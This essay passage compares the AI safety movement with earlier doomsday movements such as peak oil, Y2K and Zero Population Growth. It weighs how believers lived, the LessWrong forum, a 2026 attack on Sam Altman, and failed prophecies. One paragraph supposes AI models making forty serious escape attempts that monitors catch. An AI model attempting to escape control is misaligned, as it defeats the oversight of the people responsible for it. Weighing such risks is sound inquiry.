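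Comparing AI companies would be more like comparing countries after Y2K. If a company that spent little on safety had no more trouble than a careful rival with equally capable models, that would support the critics. But AI companies publish many of their methods and hire one another's staff, so the careless company might benefit from its rival's research, as Italy benefited from American repairs. Comparing countries would be even less useful, because people in many countries use the same few models.

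Models that anyone can download are a better comparison, because users can remove the safeguards. If millions of people ran such models for years without serious harm, that would be good evidence that models of that ability were not very dangerous, but much weaker evidence about more capable models.

These comparisons work only when the harm stays local. An Italian bank that ignored Y2K mostly put itself and its customers at risk, but a company that lost control of a superintelligent system could endanger everyone, including the companies that had been careful.

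Near misses can be more informative than a record of disasters. Kind (2025), in *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, imagines two civilisations that face the same risk from asteroids. One watches the sky and deflects the asteroids that would have hit it, collecting evidence that the danger is real, while the other doesn't look and sees nothing until an asteroid hits. Similarly, an AI company that monitors its models closely may report more incidents than a negligent one, so a reader who only counted reports would blame the wrong company. Outside evaluators could correct for this by using the same monitoring methods at every company. If they recorded forty serious escape attempts by AI models in ten years, all stopped in time, those attempts would be evidence of a real danger even though no disaster had occurred.

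## Do the people who give the warnings behave like a doomsday community?

It will take years to collect a useful record of near misses in AI. In the meantime, some critics judge the warnings by the people who believe them and call the AI safety movement a doomsday cult. Anyone can check part of that charge because it concerns conduct: how a group recruits, how its members live, whether they go into politics, how they treat doubters, and what they do when a predicted date passes.

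### Most peak oil believers prepared in private

The most detailed evidence on the earlier movements is about peak oil. Schneider-Mayerson (2013), in *National Decline as the End of the World*, estimates that between 2005 and 2010 over 200,000 Americans came to believe that oil scarcity would soon bring down industrial society. He surveyed believers twice, with 1,000 and 600 respondents, and spent three years observing them.

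Frank Kaminski, a peak oil believer who reviewed Schneider-Mayerson's later book, gives the main survey results. Nearly 75 percent of respondents had stockpiled goods, and one in five had changed occupation. About half drove less, and a third had bought a more efficient car. Some bought land or precious metals, or tried to get fit. Only 11 percent had done nothing. At least three quarters of respondents were men, about 90 percent were white, and most leaned left. They usually knew one another only through the internet.

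Schneider-Mayerson was struck by how little of the peak oil believers' response was political. Earlier American movements with similar fears had organised to change society, but most peak oil believers prepared their own households. He attributes this partly to the internet and partly to a growing tendency among Americans of all parties to think about citizenship in individual terms. In *Disaster Movies and the ‘Peak Oil’ Movement* (2013), he also blames Hollywood, which he thinks encouraged fatalism and led believers to imagine a sudden collapse. Some respondents agreed that films had influenced them. He also found that 78 percent had seen *Independence Day*, but this is weak evidence of influence because it was one of the most popular films of the 1990s.

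The respondents were not a random sample. They read two blogs, one by James Howard Kunstler, who wrote a bestseller about life after cheap oil, and one by Kathy McMahon, a psychologist who counselled people distressed by the subject. Readers who cared enough to fill in a long survey had probably prepared more than most. The results are good evidence of what committed believers did, but they don't show that three quarters of 200,000 Americans stockpiled supplies.

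Believers also disputed the portrait. In Energy Skeptic's *Review of Schneider-Mayerson “Peak Oil Apocalyptic Environmentalism and Libertarian Political Culture”*, someone who had belonged to the peak oil community since 2000 complains that Schneider-Mayerson made its members look like selfish survivalists in a cult. The review cites peak oil task forces in San Francisco, Portland and Oakland, and the Denver mayor's keynote speech at a 2005 peak oil conference. Many believers also worked quietly in local food and cycling groups, where they avoided mentioning peak oil because it frightened people.

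These examples show some believers did go into politics. But the same review says in capital letters that "there is no solution", and gives this as the reason there was no mass movement. Most people who came to the Oakland meetings never returned. Kaminski likewise says believers avoided politics because they thought decline was already unavoidable. Both objections therefore support Schneider-Mayerson's main finding, though they explain it better than disaster films do. Storing food makes sense to someone who believes nothing can stop the end, which Wojcik calls an unconditional belief.

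Doubters and believers treated each other badly. Many believers stopped mentioning the subject because friends and relatives called them "kooks" and "crackpots". On the believers' side, Kaminski writes that Schneider-Mayerson has not understood everything he has read. Kaminski may be right, but people who blame every disagreement on ignorance will find it hard to learn from critics.

### Hoping for Y2K, and stopping at two children

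Far more people prepared for Y2K. Energy Skeptic quotes Schneider-Mayerson's figure that 36 percent of Americans planned in 1999 to stockpile food and water. Most of them can't have belonged to a doomsday movement. The American Red Cross was advising households to keep several days' supplies, so stockpiling was often ordinary caution.

Committed Y2K preparers stood out for what they hoped the bug would bring. "My greatest fear is that Y2K will turn out to be a dud," J.D. Belanger wrote in 1999 in *Countryside*, a magazine that many survivalists read. He thought a collapse could teach people to live more wisely, no matter how many of them suffered. Tom Atlee, one of the left-wing activists who saw promise in the bug, hoped it would make people question their dependence on technology. Shaunti Feldhahn, an evangelical writer who hoped to win converts, told Christians to share their supplies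 rather than hoard them.

Such hopes are a reason to distrust a forecast, because people find it easier to believe what they want to happen. Hardly any people in the AI safety movement, by contrast, want the catastrophe, though many hope for a wonderful future with AI.

Zero Population Growth asked its members to stop at two children. It grew from a few hundred members to more than 30,000, according to a student history by Kathy Snell. In 1969 Stephanie Mills told her graduating class at a California college that the most humane thing she could do was to have no children at all. Ehrlich had one child and then a vasectomy.

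Keeping these promises was a far greater sacrifice than buying tinned food, and some people could not reverse their decision later. The promises had little direct effect on the population. If 30,000 members had each had one child fewer, that would have prevented about three days' worth of US births. The promises mattered mainly as an example to others and as proof that members meant what they said. Members also lobbied for contraception and legal abortion, whereas peak oil believers often made private sacrifices instead of taking political action.

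In *Why ZPG Did Not Achieve Its Goal to Lower Population*, Shragg (2025) looks back on people who chose small families in the 1970s and may now wonder whether it helped. The American population kept growing, and Shragg blames immigration. Immigration did add a great deal to that growth, since American women have mostly had about two children or fewer since the early 1970s.

### How people in AI safety live

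The AI safety movement has no close equivalent of Schneider-Mayerson's surveys, so the evidence about people's private lives comes mostly from individual stories. Nate Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he was not saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. The same year, Forbes reported that a student had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly because she feared that AI would kill her before she could graduate. She went to work for an AI safety organisation. These stories show that some people act on their fear, but not how many do.

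Changing career is an established way into the AI safety movement. The charity 80,000 Hours has encouraged people to work on AI risk for years, and in 2025 it made advanced AI its main focus. A peak oil believer who gave up an office job to farm usually expected to earn less. A programmer who moves into AI safety may earn more, especially at a frontier laboratory, so the move is weaker evidence of conviction. The programmer also hopes to prevent a disaster, whereas the farmer was preparing for one.

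Some supporters also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Thousands of its members have pledged to give away at least a tenth of their income until they retire. The pledge resembles a church tithe, except that members choose where the money goes, and much of it pays for things like malaria nets.

People who fear AI have been much more politically active than peak oil believers were. They have lobbied for laws and organised the employees' open letter of July 2026. Protesters from groups such as PauseAI have demonstrated outside AI laboratories. In September 2025, one man went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and others did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London.

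The closest thing to a religious community is LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better. In its 2016 survey, the average age was 28. About 84 percent of those who gave their sex were men, and a similar share were not religious. Those figures could also describe many computer science departments, so they are little help in judging whether the forum is a cult.

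In 2010, a member known as Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish anyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. By this reasoning, reading the post put a person in danger. Yudkowsky banned the subject and said the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. The ban made the idea famous. Some members compared the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case hell exists, and others said they had heard the same thing in Sunday school.

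Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, behaved a little like the leader of a sect when he forbade an idea because he thought it was dangerous to know. But forum users are generally free to disagree with him. In 2022 Paul Christiano published a long list of points on which he thought Yudkowsky was wrong, and it became one of the most popular posts in the forum's history.

People in this circle also don't shun those they consider dangerous, as a closed sect would. Ozy Brennan, a San Francisco Bay Area writer in the circle, has friends at Anthropic and other friends who think Anthropic is part of the problem. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Brennan describes parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct". These friendships may help explain Kokotajlo's worry that the movement is too cozy with the companies.

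### The attack on Sam Altman

In April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Soon afterwards, police arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to kill everyone inside. By May, prosecutors had charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder.

Religion News Service reports that the suspect had discussed violence against technology leaders in an online chat. In a January podcast interview, he called himself an "AI safetyist" and named Yudkowsky as an influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness.

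People in AI safety overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". On that view, violence wouldn't even achieve its aim, because OpenAI would continue without Altman and its rivals would continue too. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop quickly, blamed the movement, writing that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. He included a photograph of the murderer Charles Manson.

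The attack is evidence that fear of AI can contribute to violence. If someone is certain that a few executives are about to kill everyone, attacking them can look like self-defence, so people who speak publicly about extinction have good reason to keep saying that it is not self-defence. But one attack is a very poor guide to how often this happens. Suppose that 100,000 people expect AI to kill everyone, and that one of them commits an attack in a year. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate would run from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000, which is too wide to show whether the group is remarkably peaceful or alarmingly violent.

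There has been other violence near the movement. Reporters have linked the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the Bay Area's rationalist scene, to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, although it is unclear how much fear of AI had to do with them. None of this affects whether the warnings are true, just as radical environmentalists' 1998 arson at a Colorado ski resort was not evidence about how ski runs affect forests.

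### Does failed prophecy strengthen belief?

Pessimists Archive predicts that Yudkowsky will never admit a mistake. Many people expect this of anyone who predicts the end of the world, partly because of a famous study from the 1950s.

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a great flood would strike on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined her group under false pretences, along with paid observers. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Martin then said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. According to the psychologists' 1956 book, *When Prophecy Fails*, her followers had shown little interest in recruiting before, but now eagerly sought publicity and converts.

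Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs clash. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy cannot easily accept that the prophecy was false. He may find it less painful to explain the failure away, and each new convert makes the explanation feel more believable. The theory therefore predicts that the most committed believers will try hardest to recruit after being proved wrong.

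Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked this account against Festinger's own papers, some of them only recently unsealed. The group had been recruiting for months before December. Martin's chief follower, a doctor named Charles Laughead, had written to more than fifty editors and publishers, and the group was planning a book. The psychologists also classified similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and they treated this as part of a period of little recruiting. When she spent an hour and a half with an airman on 18 December, they presented it as a good example of her efforts to win converts.

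Riecken also helped cause the events he was supposed to observe. Martin's followers revered him as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up too much to doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the world being spared.

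The group soon broke up. Martin went on to lead another spiritual movement, and her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. Kelly also lists later studies of Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions did not increase recruiting and often reduced it. He thinks scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because a group that still exists is much easier to study than one that fell apart.

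In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says that Kelly's focus on recruiting is too narrow. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to flying saucers in general after the prophecy failed. Gulyas also doubts that flaws in one study weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance much, since psychologists have tested it in many other ways.

Kelly's evidence is strong enough to rule out Martin's group as proof that a failed prediction strengthens belief. Gulyas's point is compatible with that evidence, since people can drop a date and keep the worldview that produced it. Both points fit the secular movements fairly well. The Oil Drum, the best-known peak oil website, stopped publishing in 2013, and most of the movement's followers drifted away. But Kaminski still wrote in 2017 that nobody could avert decline, and Ehrlich conceded only that his dates were wrong.

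### What AI forecasters do when a date passes

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have behaved quite differently from the believers in Festinger's account. They revise their dates openly and admit their misses, although their newer forecasts leave them an excuse if companies slow down. But forecasters can change their dates for what AI will be able to do and still fear catastrophe. A date for the catastrophe itself would be a harder test, and few people have offered one. Yudkowsky came close in 2017, when he bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world by the start of 2030. Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if it has not. Ignoring interest, this was a good bet for Yudkowsky only if he put the chance of the world ending that way by then above 50 percent. He has said he made the bet partly as a joke about Caplan's habit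 of winning bets, so it is an uncertain guide to his beliefs.

Still, the bet has a date and a stake, like Ehrlich's bet on metals. If the world still exists in 2030, Yudkowsky's explanation for losing will be worth noting. He could reasonably say that progress was slower than he expected if that was true, but not if superintelligent machines had by then been working harmlessly for two years.

### When does a likeness to religion mean anything?

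The philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of this community who now criticises it, told Religion News Service that the ideologies behind the race to build advanced AI amount to a "secular religion". Torres compares the moment when machines overtake people to the Rapture, when Christ is supposed to carry believers up to heaven, and fears of extinction to the last judgment. Torres applies this both to people who want to speed AI up and to those who want to stop it. Brennan thinks it is dishonest to group them together, because Andreessen expects AI to be something like the internet, while many AI safety supporters expect either extinction or immortality.

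Jones (2022), in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, cautions more generally that although a text that draws on religious prophecy will probably contain images of catastrophe, not every text with such images draws on religion. For example, after the attacks of September 2001, President Bush said that terrorists might burrow deeper into caves, and some scholars heard an allusion to the Book of Revelation, where sinners hide in caves from God. Jones thinks it more likely that Bush mentioned caves because the Taliban were hiding in them.

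Jones also warns that people call an opponent's ideas "apocalyptic" to make them seem irrational by association. He proposes that scholars claim a religious influence only where a secular thinker explicitly mentions a religious text, figure or idea and finds it appealing. This rule will miss some real influences, but it stops readers from finding prophecy everywhere. The LessWrong members who mentioned Pascal's wager don't meet the standard, because they were pointing out a resemblance and mostly didn't find it appealing. Torres's echoes are even weaker evidence, because any account of everyone dying, including an astronomer's account of an asteroid impact, will resemble the last judgment in some way.

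Some scholars accept the apocalyptic label and defend it. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, concedes that talk of the end of the world is politically dangerous because it can discourage debate by making the future seem fixed, and can lead people to give up or accept harsh measures. But he thinks some groups need it. Slavery was so deeply built into American society that ordinary reforms offered enslaved people little, and visions of the end inspired revolts such as Nat Turner's in 1831. For people in that position, imagining the end of the existing order shows how deep the injustice goes and makes another order thinkable. Davidson sees no such justification when powerful people use the same language.

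By this standard, Altman and Amodei are poorly placed to talk about the end of the world, since they run two of the companies that might bring it about. An ordinary person who has no say in what they build has a better claim, though not nearly as strong as Turner's. Davidson also discusses the political theorist Alison McQueen, who defends using images of catastrophe to get people to prevent it, provided the speaker leaves open how to do so. The employees' open letter fits that description better than Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide ban. But these are standards for judging political speech, and whether a warning is true doesn't depend on the speaker's place in society. An astronomer with a comfortable job can still be right that an asteroid is coming.

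### Can a strange group be right?

Most of the behavior that makes a group look like a doomsday community follows from sincere belief, whether or not the belief is true. Someone who expects the world to end within ten years has little reason to save for retirement. Soares's empty retirement account is therefore good evidence that he believes his warnings, but almost no evidence about whether they are true. If he were saving for retirement, critics would reasonably call him a hypocrite.

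How a group handles evidence matters more. If its members punish doubt and repeat only the news that suits them, they would keep giving the warning even if the danger disappeared, so an outsider learns little from hearing it. The warning might still be correct. Among the people who warned about Y2K, de Jager changed his forecast when the repairs went well and North did not, though both were talking about the same computer fault.

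People in AI safety argue openly and often admit mistakes, which makes their warnings more informative than Gary North's warnings about Y2K. But many of them read the same forum, go to the same parties and learned the argument from the same few writers. If fifty such people each put the risk at 10 percent, an outsider should count them as far fewer than fifty separate opinions. Yoshua Bengio's warning adds more, because he had spent decades researching AI at universities before he came to share their fear.
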